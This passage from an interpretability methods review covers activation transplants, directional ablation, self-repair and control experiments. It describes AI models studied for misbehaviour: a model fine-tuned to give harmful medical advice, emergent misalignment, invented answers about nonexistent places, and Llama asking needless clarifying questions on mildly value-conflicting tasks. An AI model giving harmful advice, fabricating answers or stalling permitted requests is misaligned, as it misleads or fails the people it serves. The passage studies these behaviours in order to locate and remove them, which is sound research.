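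The second behaviour was inventing answers about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated real names from fake ones. But adding the difference between the two groups' means made the model refuse less often. A direction built from the output weights for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%. This direction also separated real names from fake ones, but its cosine similarity with a direction built from the output weights for refusals was only 0.12.

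Galeone and colleagues then rotated the cautious direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a harder set of questions, refusals rose from 40% to 73% for names that sounded invented and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the rotation helped, since they didn't test the unrotated direction on the harder set. On an easier set of 20 fake names, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the cautious direction, 18 with the rotated one and 16 with only the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the cautious one.

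They tried the whole-state transplant only on the format, so we don't know whether transplanting the right whole state would also have stopped the model from inventing capitals. If it had, the information needed to refuse would be somewhere in the activation, and the directions they tried would have missed part of it. If it had failed, the problem would be the layer, the position or the recipient.

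One of their side results is relevant to transplants between models. Before instruction tuning, real names scored 23.2 higher than fake names along the cautious direction. After tuning, fake names scored 49.8 higher, although the direction had hardly changed. Training seems to have moved the activations along an existing direction. Transplanting the coordinate from the tuned model into the base model could test whether that movement matters.

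### Checking what came across

The meaning of a successful transplant depends on the choice of donor. In the digit task, Darade and Thorat used three donors for each prompt, each differing from the prompt in only one of N, B and D. The model kept its original answer every time when the donor differed in N or B, but almost always gave the donor's answer when it differed in D. Probes on the D token could decode quantities that depended on all three numbers, but the output positions used only D from that token.

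*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) applied this kind of check to attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke first found heads whose removal damaged one kind of task, such as arithmetic with clock times. He then checked that a probe could read the task from the heads' outputs, and that putting a head's own output back repaired the damage. Finally, he copied the output into a prompt for a different computation, for instance from a prompt for adding times into one for subtracting them.

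The first results for the clock task in Qwen were promising. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the leading head's output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Copying that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as likely.

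This result is not enough to show that the head transferred addition. As a control, Quirke also copied the head's output from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the recipient, and the addition answer's log-probability rose by 1.338. Other candidate answers became more likely as well. The head was probably carrying general context, such as the fact that the question was about times.

Eight heads or groups of heads that mattered for processing the prompt went through the transfer test, and none transferred a computation cleanly. In five cases the probability of the donor's answer barely changed or fell, and in three the effect was too broad. The tests covered only about half of the combinations of model and task. They also transplanted only the outputs of selected heads, so they don't show whether transplanting the full residual stream, or a direction in it, could transfer the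 computation.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) choose the donor so that different explanations predict different answers. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B first answers a question about who owns something by writing a name. The user then supplies a table of names and locker codes and asks for the code of the person just named. The name token is the supposed carrier, meaning the component whose removal or replacement should abolish the effect.

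Say the owner is Jeff in the recipient's conversation and Bill in the donor's, and the two conversations have different tables. After a whole-state transplant of the name token at layer 4, there are three informative answers:

- Jeff's code in the recipient's table, if the transplant has no effect.
- Bill's code in the donor's table, if the activation somehow carries the donor's finished answer.
- Bill's code in the recipient's table, if the activation carries the name and the recipient looks it up.

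If both conversations used the same table, the donor's answer and the lookup answer would be identical. He and Wu show why this matters with two small models, one trained to pass on a finished answer and the other to pass on a name for lookup. An ordinary transplant produced the donor's answer in all 512 cases in both models. When the three possible answers were distinct, the first model still gave the donor's answer in all 512 cases, but the second gave the lookup answer in all 512.

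In Qwen, the model gave the lookup answer in 12 of 128 cases before the transplant and 71 afterwards. It gave the donor's finished answer in 5 cases before and only 11 afterwards. The transplant changed 72 answers. When He and Wu restored the recipient's attention pattern at the answer position in layers 20 to 27, 71 of the 72 changed answers reverted to the original. So the transplanted name acts by changing which row of the table the model reads.

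Ablating the carrier gave a less striking result. When an average replaced the information that later positions could read from the name token, correct answers fell from 100 to 69 of 128. Most answers stayed correct, probably because the model could work out the owner again from the earlier conversation. An ablation alone would therefore make the name token look less important than the transplant shows it to be. The transplant and ablation results aren't directly comparable, though, because the transplant changed one layer's activation while the ablation changed what attention could read at every layer. Because the transplant moved the token's whole state, it shows that the token carries the name but doesn't identify a direction within that state.

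### When a transplant fails

If transplanting the harmful-advice model's coordinate along a direction into the parent leaves the parent's answers unchanged, the direction may be irrelevant, or the parent may lack the fine-tuned later layers that respond to it.

The prompt can also override a signal that the recipient is able to use. Quirke gave Qwen comparison questions that didn't specify what to compare. Adding a function vector for one kind of comparison raised success from 26.7% to 80.0%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success was zero with or without the vector, so testing only those prompts would have made the vector look ineffective.

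In his small transformers, trained to add and subtract, a direction can sometimes override an explicit instruction. In one of three training runs, adding the direction raised the rate of overrides from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The models from the other two runs never developed a compact signal to transplant. Model size may also matter. Galeone and colleagues found almost the same angle between their two directions in Gemma 2-9B as in the 2B model, but the larger model was harder to steer.

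Transplants between separately trained models are harder still. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map from the activations of Pythia-160M to those of the larger Pythia-410M. The translated activations pointed in almost the same direction as the larger model's own, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Zhang and Xin then inserted the translated activations into the larger model while it answered 396 questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

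| What the larger model received | Replies containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| Its own activations, put back | 8.8% |
| Translated activations, added weakly | 9.3% |
| Translated activations as replacements | 0.3% |
| The same replacements, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Random vectors of normal length as replacements | 0.0% |

Putting the model's own activations back changed nothing, so the insertion procedure was sound. The translated vectors were far too short (about 0.85 instead of 68.7), but correcting their length hardly helped. Zhang and Xin conclude that two activations can be very similar by a standard measure even when the recipient model can compute with only one of them.

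The replacements support that conclusion, but the weak additions don't, because the smaller model may have had no useful information to pass on. When it sent ordinary text instead, the larger model did no better than alone, with 8.3% of replies containing the right answer.

A parent and its fine-tuned copy start from the same weights, so they should be much more compatible than the two Pythia models. Even so, a failed transplant needs a positive control, such as another direction known to change this recipient's answers on the same prompts. The reverse transplant, copying the parent's coordinate into the fine-tuned model, also helps. If it makes harmful advice rarer, the fine-tuned model was using the direction, even though the parent couldn't.

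## Ablating a direction

Directional ablation removes an activation's coordinate along the candidate direction d and keeps everything perpendicular to it:

h′ = h − (d·h)d

For h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 1)/√2, as in the transplant example, the coordinate d·h is 7/√2. Multiplying this by d gives (3.5, 3.5), and subtracting that from h leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The coordinate along d is now 0, while the coordinate along the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 is still −0.71.

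Ablating the direction d has the same effect as transplanting the coordinate along d from a donor where it is zero. Some researchers set the coordinate to an average value instead, since zero may be unusual for the model.

In this example, removing d shortens the vector from 5 to 0.71 because h pointed mostly along d. In a real model, one direction usually accounts for a small part of an activation. If it accounts for 10% of the squared length, removing it shortens the vector by about 5%.

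### One layer or every layer

If we ablate a direction d at only one layer, later layers can write along it again. In the three-dimensional example from the first section, the coordinate along d is 2.0 after layer 1. Ablating d there sets the coordinate to 0, but layer 2 still adds its usual 0.8, so the final coordinate is 0.8 instead of 2.8. A real layer might add more than usual if it can compute the same information from the rest of the stream or from other token positions.

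*Looped transformers*, which send the stream through the same layers several times, are an extreme case. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined two of them, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro loses concepts at the end of each pass and derives them again in the next. Huginn adds the encoded prompt back into the computation on each of its 16 passes. When the researchers cut off that input from the eighth pass onwards, the answer's median rank among candidate tokens worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one pass. Huginn was evidently recomputing the answer continually rather than storing it, so deleting the answer from the stream once would have little lasting effect.

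All-layer ablation removes the coordinate at every layer so that later layers cannot restore it. Aamir and Bin Adil, for instance, removed it at the input, middle and output of each layer. The method comes from 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues on how chat models represent refusal.

Ablating d at one layer tests whether the rest of the model depends on what the stream holds along d at that point, while ablating it at every layer tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without using d anywhere. If layers 15 and 25 of the medical model both write the harmful-advice direction, ablating it only after layer 15 may do little, because layer 25 writes it again. Ablating it at every layer blocks both contributions but doesn't show which layer mattered. *The Pain Axis* (2026), which studied a direction linked to expressions of distress, therefore ran the ablation at all layers, in bands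 of layers, and at only the layer the direction came from.

All-layer ablation also disrupts more unrelated behaviour, because the same direction may serve a different function at another layer. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) altered models so that their answers resembled impaired speech, such as that of people with aphasia. When the direction associated with an impairment was removed after every layer, the impairment went away, but the unimpaired model's answer also changed in all 54 settings. In one set of tests, removing random directions eliminated the impairment 21 times out of 27, so the impairment may not have depended on the direction associated with it.

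A behaviour's direction can also change from layer to layer, so a direction found at layer 40 may be the wrong one to remove at layer 10. *The Pain Axis* dealt with this by combining the directions from a band of layers and removing the small subspace that captured most of them.

### Clarifying questions in Llama

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) used all-layer ablation to study when Llama-3.3-70B asks a clarifying question instead of doing what the user asked. He asked it to do 100 tasks that conflicted mildly with the values models usually learn, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. Llama responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question, which the study calls a derailment. A panel of language models classified the replies.

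The candidate direction was a difference of means at layer 40 of 80, at the last token of the prompt. Jalal-Kamali split the requests in half, built the direction from one half and tested it on the other, then swapped them. In each test, he compared the normal model with the same model after removing either the candidate direction or a random direction at all 80 layers.

| Derailments out of 50 | First split | Second split |
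|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 21 | 23 |
| Candidate direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Almost all the changes were toward fewer derailments. In the first split, 14 requests stopped producing a derailment and 2 started to. In the second, 18 stopped and none started. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in the first split and 44 of the 50 in the second, so it affected the model but not its tendency to derail. This is good evidence that the tendency depends on the candidate direction, although each split had only one random direction for comparison.

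Over both splits, derailments fell from 44 to 14, a drop of 68%. Some of the remaining 14 may come from error in the estimated direction. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82. If both are equally noisy estimates of one true direction, each has a cosine similarity of about √0.82, or 0.91, with it. Removing the estimate would then leave 1 − 0.82, or 18%, of any signal along the true direction, which could be enough to cause some derailments.

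Other signals probably contribute as well. Jalal-Kamali also added the direction at layer 40 with strengths from −12 to 12, and derailments rose steadily from 0% at −12 to 86% at 12. The requests that still derailed after ablation could therefore still be affected by the direction. Perhaps the other signals are sometimes enough to produce a clarifying question when this one is at zero, but not when it is strongly negative. The comparison is rough because a strength of 12 is about the median length of an activation at that layer, 12.1.

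Some of the requests may also be so ambiguous that a clarifying question is the obvious reply. A probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had generated none of the replies, predicted the derailments with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 (chance is 0.5). The large model may therefore produce some clarifying questions in response to the prompt itself, with little contribution from the candidate direction.

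Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most of the behaviour. I would claim only that most of the derailments on these requests depended on it. The experiment also can't show where the behaviour came from, since there was no parent model that lacked it.

### Self-repair

A small effect can also come from *self-repair*, where later components make up for the loss of an earlier one. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this by removing attention heads in several model families. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If the direct effect is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

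Normalisation can cause self-repair even if no later layer changes what it does. When ablation turns (3, 4) into (−0.5, 0.5), the perpendicular coordinate stays at −0.71 but goes from 14% of the vector's length to all of it, so after normalisation the next layer receives it about seven times as large. The effect is much smaller in a real activation. If ablation removes 10% of the squared length, normalisation enlarges everything else by about 5%. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

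Removing a head can also lower the score by less than the head contributed because a later component was partly cancelling that contribution. Say a head adds x to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by 0.3x rather than x.

Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it overshot, so the model did better without the head. They also warn that ablation creates activations the model would never produce by itself, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this.

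### Backups and counterweights

Newer studies disagree about whether components start compensating after an ablation or were already responding in the same way before it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, argue that some components are *backups*, which become important once others are removed. They used a well-studied task in which GPT-2 small should predict "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing the right name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads.

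Removing the three main heads reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to that lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. The total drop was about 0.85, three times the drop when the backups were free to change.

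Gong and colleagues found that removing other sets of three heads hurt the model about as much but didn't bring out the same backups, so the backups weren't just a response to damage. Similarly, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that compensation in a vision model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

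Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to step in. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting the signal in these neurons, they turned it down by degrees and measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution roughly followed a straight line:

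E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the signal has the value for the opposite verdict. The constant γ is how strongly the later component responds to the signal, and "own" is what that component contributes without it.

A made-up component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the normal model and +1 when the signal is gone. It follows the same rule in both states, though someone who only compared the two contributions might think it had switched on to repair the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a *counterweight*.

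Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. To check for a sudden switch, the researchers fitted each line using only λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the component's range. This is fairly strong evidence that the components respond gradually on this task. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that self-repair has a single explanation, because the researchers studied one task at one token position and chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity.

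The two accounts overlap. Gong and colleagues also found that the more main heads they removed, the more the backups contributed, which is compatible with a gradual response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one by one and found both effects. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress the answer suppressed it less. But cutting only the removed heads' direct input to the backups did not produce the backup response. So the backup response, at least, isn't just a fixed reaction to that direct input.

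If other parts of the model normally cancel 70% of a direction's effect, the direction's net contribution is small, and the small drop after ablation measures it correctly. But if other parts take over the direction's role only when it is missing, the drop understates how much the model normally relies on it.

All-layer ablation doesn't rule out either kind of self-repair. It stops later layers from writing along d again, but they can still push the output the same way along other directions. One could hold later components at their original outputs, as Gong and colleagues did, to measure how much of the ablation's effect they were offsetting. These studies removed heads and neurons rather than a direction behind a learned behaviour, so we can't infer from them how much repair to expect in the medical model.

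### Restoration tests

A restoration test removes something, puts all or part of it back, and measures how much of the damage disappears. Putting everything back at the same place only checks the software, because it recreates the original run. The test is informative when the researcher restores only one of several removed parts, or restores the part at a later layer.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tried the former on a model with four parallel residual streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and calculated:

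recovery = 1 − (damage with one restored) / (damage with both removed)

Damage was measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. If removing both streams causes a divergence of 2.0 and restoring one reduces it to 0.5, recovery is 75% of the damage.

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 recovered most of the loss (81% and 75% respectively, averaged over layers). Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the two are redundant. Streams 1 and 3 differed more, even though their activations were quite similar. Restoring stream 3 recovered 82%, compared with 67% for stream 1.

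Restoring one of two removed streams is the same as removing only the other, so the test compares removing each stream separately with removing both. The same comparison would be useful for directions. If two candidate directions each have little effect when removed alone but a large effect when removed together, either one can probably substitute for the other. Peng and colleagues' numbers don't apply to directions, since they removed whole streams in an unusual architecture and counted any change in the predictions as damage.

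*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) ablated a single direction at layer 5 and restored it at a later layer. The ablation reduced accuracy on a navigation task by 13.2 points, to 34.0%. Adding the direction back at layer 6, at half a standard deviation of its usual coordinate, raised accuracy to 42.0%, recovering about 60% of the loss. Adding it back at layer 7 instead gave 41.2%. This suggests that later layers use the direction. The rest of the loss might come from the amount added back, or from computation that needed the direction before it was restored.

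The study repeated the test at layers 20 and 21, found no recovery, and cites this as evidence that the recoverable information is specific to layer 5. But ablation at layer 20 hadn't reduced accuracy, so there was no lost accuracy to recover there. The size of the layer 5 effect is also uncertain, because the drop was 27.6 points in another run from the same study.

A restoration test needs its own controls, because adding the direction might improve accuracy even in a model without the ablation, and so might adding a random direction. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, pushing an impaired model along the impairment's own direction restored normal speech almost twice as often as pushing it along a random one, but in fewer than one in ten attempts. Restoration also doesn't show what information a component carries. Restoring the outputs of the attention heads Quirke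 studied repaired most of the damage, but the heads failed to transfer the computation they seemed to perform.

### Reading the size of the drop

Suppose the medical model gives harmful answers to 40% of health questions, and ablating the candidate direction reduces this to zero. The harmful answers then depended on the direction, for these questions and this kind of ablation. But the direction may not represent harmful advice. It might represent that the question is about health, and without that signal the model may not give the advice it learned in fine-tuning. The ablation could also have left the model unable to write a sensible answer. We would therefore want to check whether it still answers health questions well and whether its answers on other subjects have changed.

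Even a large drop in performance after ablation doesn't show that the model needs the underlying information, because another copy may remain. In Jiang's bracket-counting transformer, removing the probe's direction reduced accuracy by almost a third even though another copy remained. Jiang concludes that ablating one direction is not a test of necessity. This is true of the information, but the drop still supports the narrower claim that the model as it stands depends on that direction.

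If ablating a direction reduced the rate of a behaviour from 40% to 15%, that would show that some of the behaviour depends on the direction. It wouldn't show that 62.5% of the behaviour is in the direction, because the effects of separate ablations needn't sum to 100%. If two directions can each produce the behaviour alone, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both eliminates it. If the behaviour requires both directions, removing either one reduces it by 100%, so the two effects sum to 200%.

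*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) transplanted a whole state, removed the part along a candidate direction, and found that at least half of the effect survived. It rightly claims only that the behaviour runs through the direction, not that the direction fully accounts for it. Removing further directions one after another, as Jiang did, may account for more of the effect, but linear methods can still miss some of it. In vision models, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that projecting out a concept can leave information that only nonlinear methods recover.

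If the rate stays at 40%, the model can produce the behaviour without the direction in this test. It may still use the direction normally, with a backup mechanism taking over after the ablation. The ablation may also have removed very little. Jiang found that one probe direction in a pretrained model accounted for no more of the activations' variation than a random direction, so the tiny effect of removing it was uninformative. He doesn't interpret a single-direction ablation unless the direction accounts for at least three times as much variation as a random one.

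A null result can also come from the way we measure the behaviour. With 100 questions, a fall from 40% to 35% could easily be chance. Or the direction may affect something the score doesn't capture. *The Pain Axis* raises this possibility for its distress direction, which could influence a model in ways that never show up in its text. The medical model, for example, might give just as many harmful answers after the ablation but state them less confidently, which a count of harmful answers would miss.

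## Showing that an effect belongs to the direction tested

Suppose a transplant along the harmful-advice direction raises the parent model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 30%. The direction may be responsible, but the increase could also come from a bug in the code, or any push of that size might have the same effect. If either alternative were true, some other intervention would work just as well, so researchers run that intervention as a control.

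### The recipient's own state

The simplest control puts the recipient's own activation back where it came from, which should change nothing. If the output changes, the software caused the change, perhaps by rounding the numbers when saving them. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) ran four such checks alongside each real intervention: adding zero, returning the activation untouched, replacing it with itself, and replacing it with a saved copy.

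These checks can miss errors in the code. Code that reads and writes at layer 12 instead of the intended layer 20 still passes, as does code that never runs. It helps to add a transplant whose result is known in advance. For example, copying the whole state at the last layer and last position must produce the donor's next token.

To test ablation, Aamir and Bin Adil generated both sets of replies with the same modified software and changed only whether the ablation was on. The looping replies they saw in Llama therefore couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the ablation.

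### A donor with the same answer

Inserting any foreign activation might disturb the recipient or carry over general context such as the topic. A donor that already behaves like the recipient can be used to test for this. In the medical case, the model trained on the matched set of sound answers is a good choice. If its activations also make the parent give harmful advice, the training on bad advice can't be the cause.

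This control is most useful for whole-state transplants. In a coordinate transplant, it may barely change the activation. In the earlier example, the transplant moved the recipient's coordinate from 4.95 to the donor's 7.78, a change of 2.83. A donor with the same answer might have a coordinate of 5.10, which would be a change of only 0.15, so it would be unsurprising to see no effect.

In multiple-choice tests, "the same answer" could mean the same label or the same meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering vectors with five random vectors of equal length. With the original answer encoding, the average standardised effect was 4.94, ranging from 4.84 to 5.06 depending on the random vector. With the encoding reversed, the average was about zero. If the steering vectors had affected only the meaning of the answer, reversing the encoding should have made little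 difference. The comparison with random vectors therefore showed that the effect was real, but it couldn't show what the steering vectors represented.

### Random and unrelated directions

The usual control for an additive transplant is to add a random vector of the same length. This tests whether adding any vector of that length would produce the behaviour.

One random direction isn't enough as a control, because it may have an effect of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model's stories towards or away from social events. Its random direction lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 points at double that strength. The tested direction had much larger effects. At the lower strength, the rate was 23.7 points higher than with the random direction when the tested direction was pushed one way, and 17.8 points lower when it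 was pushed the other way. But with only one random direction, we can't tell how large an effect a random direction normally has.

Random directions may also be too weak a comparison, since the model may make little use of most of them. A stronger test uses a direction with an unrelated meaning, such as formality. If pushing the parent towards formal prose produces as much harmful advice as the candidate direction does, the effect isn't specific to the candidate. The researcher should check that the formality direction makes the text more formal, because otherwise it is no better a comparison than a random one. It should also be built as carefully as the candidate. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used 12 pairs of contrasting descriptions for each of the persona, style and topic subspaces.

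Another option is to build the control from the same examples as the candidate but with scrambled labels. *SteerCheck* (2026) does this by flipping signs at random:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢΔᵢ

Here Δᵢ is the activation difference within the i-th pair of examples, and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The control uses the same examples and calculation but randomizes which member of each pair is labelled as showing the behaviour.

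However, a control made by flipping the signs of some pairs' differences may also keep much of the candidate direction. If all four pairs in a small dataset have the difference (3, 4), flipping the sign of one pair's difference gives an average of (1.5, 2). This points in the same direction as (3, 4), so the control would be identical to the candidate once both were rescaled to equal length. Real pairs agree less closely, but it's worth checking the cosine similarity between the control and the candidate before treating the control as unrelated.

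Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore included random controls that changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the tested direction did, measured by KL divergence. This matching succeeded for 94.7% of the controls attempted. Over 109 steering settings, difference-of-means directions moved the behaviour the intended way by 0.124 on average, while the effects of the matched controls, of ordinary random vectors and of shuffled-label directions all stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the effect was specific to the tested directions, though, as the paper notes, it doesn't show that each direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour.

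### Coherence and general ability

An intervention can also change the score by breaking the model. To keep gibberish from counting as misaligned, Nadaf has a judge model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

The coherence rule makes it harder for a transplant to pass the test but easier for an ablation. Suppose the medical model gives 100 coherent answers, 40 of them harmful. After an ablation, only 50 of its 100 answers are coherent, and 20 of those are harmful. Harmful answers have fallen from 40% to 20% of all answers, but they are still 40% of the coherent ones. The ablation has made the model less coherent without improving its advice, so studies of ablation should report both rates.

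General ability can affect the result in less obvious ways. In Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation study, the ablation also affected the model's first answer, and a model that gets fewer questions right has fewer correct answers to abandon. They therefore counted only questions where the model's first answer was correct both with and without the ablation.

### Why a random direction is a weak control for ablation

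In an additive transplant, the researcher can give the random vector any length. But an ablation removes only the part of the activation that lies along the chosen direction, and for a random direction that part is almost nothing.

In n dimensions, the squared coordinates of an activation along n perpendicular directions add up to its squared length, L². Along a random direction, the squared coordinate averages L²/n, so a typical coordinate has size L/√n. For an activation of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions, that is 100/64, or about 1.6. Removing a component of that size shortens the activation from 100 to about 99.99.

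Now suppose the activation has a coordinate of 30 along the candidate direction. Ablating that direction removes 9% of the activation's squared length and moves the activation about 19 times as far as the random ablation does. If harmful answers become less common only after the candidate is ablated, the behaviour may depend on that direction in particular, or it may be sensitive to any removal of that size.

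*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the effects of removing concept directions and random directions in several models, measuring how well the remaining activations separated examples with and without the concept. Removing a concept direction reduced the separation by 66.3% on average, and the median reduction was 2,552 times that from a random direction. But the paper also reports that random directions have only the effect expected by chance, which is 1/n, where n is the number of dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, any direction that removes 66.3% of the separation would therefore have about 2,700 times the effect of a random one. The 66.3% is informative, but the ratio mostly reflects the number of dimensions.

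When Jalal-Kamali removed a random direction, the model's wording changed. This shows that the ablation had some effect, but not that it disturbed the model as much as removing the candidate direction did. A tiny change can determine which of two equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the reply will then differ.

Removing the same number of random directions as candidate directions doesn't solve the problem. In the 5,120-dimensional model that Nadaf studied, four random directions together contain on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length.

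Random ablation is a more demanding control in very small models. The bracket-matching transformers that Sharma and colleagues studied have 64 dimensions, so eight random directions contain, on average, 12.5% of a residual-stream vector's squared length. That may be why removing a few random directions did so much damage. The result was similar whether the researchers removed half of each coordinate, all of it, or one and a half times its value.

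### Removing an equal amount

A fairer control for ablation is to remove another direction that accounts for the same share of the residual stream's squared norm as the candidate. For a unit vector d and residual stream activations h, we can calculate this share as the average of (d·h)² over the test prompts, divided by the average of ‖h‖².

One way is to mix two perpendicular directions. Let p have a large share and q a small one, and choose them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated (the product of the two coordinates averages to zero). The mixture c = cos θ · p + sin θ · q then has the share

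share(c) = cos²θ · share(p) + sin²θ · share(q)

If p has a share of 20% and q has almost none, setting cos²θ to 0.45 gives c a share of 9%, the same as the candidate in the example. If p and q are both perpendicular to the candidate, c contains none of it. Random directions could also reach 9%, but in 4,096 dimensions this would take about 370 of them. Removing them all would take a little from nearly everything the model represents, which is a different kind of damage from removing a single direction.

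The directions that *SteerCheck* draws from the eight dimensions with the most variation would also make better ablation controls than fully random ones, though their share of the total variation would still need checking. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction held 1.63% to 4.82% of the total variation, while random directions held 0.049% to 0.259% on average. Removing a direction learned from shuffled labels also barely affected the study's probe, but that direction is a better control than a random one only if it holds about as much variation as the learned direction.

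*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) builds a control set for sparse autoencoder features by adding other features to the set in random order until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the features under test. Removing either set then takes a similar amount out of the residual stream.

One can also match the distance moved rather than the amount removed. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* replaced the change caused by an ablation with an unrelated change of the same length at the same position. For a single direction, the equivalent is

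h′ = h − (d·h)r

where r is a random unit vector. In our example, this moves the activation 30 units along r, although its coordinate there is normally only about 1.6 in either direction. Ablating the candidate only brings its coordinate to zero, which may be far less unusual for the model. If the behaviour survives the size-matched push, that is strong evidence against a general sensitivity to disturbance. If it doesn't, the push may simply have been too strange.

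Aamir and Bin Adil treated their ablation of the failing direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as another kind of negative control, since a change in behaviour would have suggested that ablation disturbs the model generally. But models can differ in how well they tolerate ablation, so a rejected direction with a similar share in Qwen2.5-7B, where the ablation succeeded, would have been a better comparison.

Even a well-matched control can be hard to interpret. A direction with a large share probably does something, so it may affect the behaviour independently of the direction being tested. Using several matched directions is therefore better than using one.

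### An effect through an inactive pathway

These controls compare the candidate direction with other interventions. They can miss a problem that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which is that an intervention can produce its effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A hypothetical model's state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and its output is b. On normal inputs, a is either 1 or −1 and b is always 0, so the output is always 0 and a never affects it.

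Let d = (1, 1)/√2, and suppose we transplant the coordinate along d from a donor with a = 1 into a recipient with a = −1. The donor (1, 0) has a coordinate of 1/√2 and the recipient (−1, 0) has −1/√2, so the gap is √2. Multiplying the gap by d gives (1, 1), and adding that to the recipient gives (0, 1), which changes the output from 0 to 1.

The transplant works because d combines two directions, a and b. The donor and recipient differ in a, but a doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *causally disconnected*. They call b *dormant* because it affects the output but never varies. Copying only a, only b, or the whole state would leave the output at 0.

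Ablation can also create an output. Removing the coordinate along d turns (−1, 0) into (−½, ½), which gives an output of ½, and turns (1, 0) into (½, −½), which gives an output of −½.

Their own toy network also has a working pathway. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Transplanting along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 5, the same as in the x = 5 run. Ablating that direction when x = 1 gives (½, −½, 1) and an output of 0. The direction appears both sufficient and necessary, even though the unmodified network carries the signal entirely through the third number.

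### The example from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used the same Mary-and-John task as Gong and colleagues, in which the right answer is the name that isn't repeated. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads, called name movers, use it to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 appears to play almost no part.

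That MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. A subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions in the hidden state therefore has no effect on the MLP's output.

The researchers used distributed alignment search to find directions that carried the name-order signal. This method adjusts a direction until transplanting along it produces the desired output. They searched once in the MLP's hidden state and once in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the results of transplanting from prompts with the names in the opposite order. A figure above 100% in the middle column means that the wrong name tended to score higher than the correct one.

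| What they transplanted | Reduction in the correct name's lead | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden state | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
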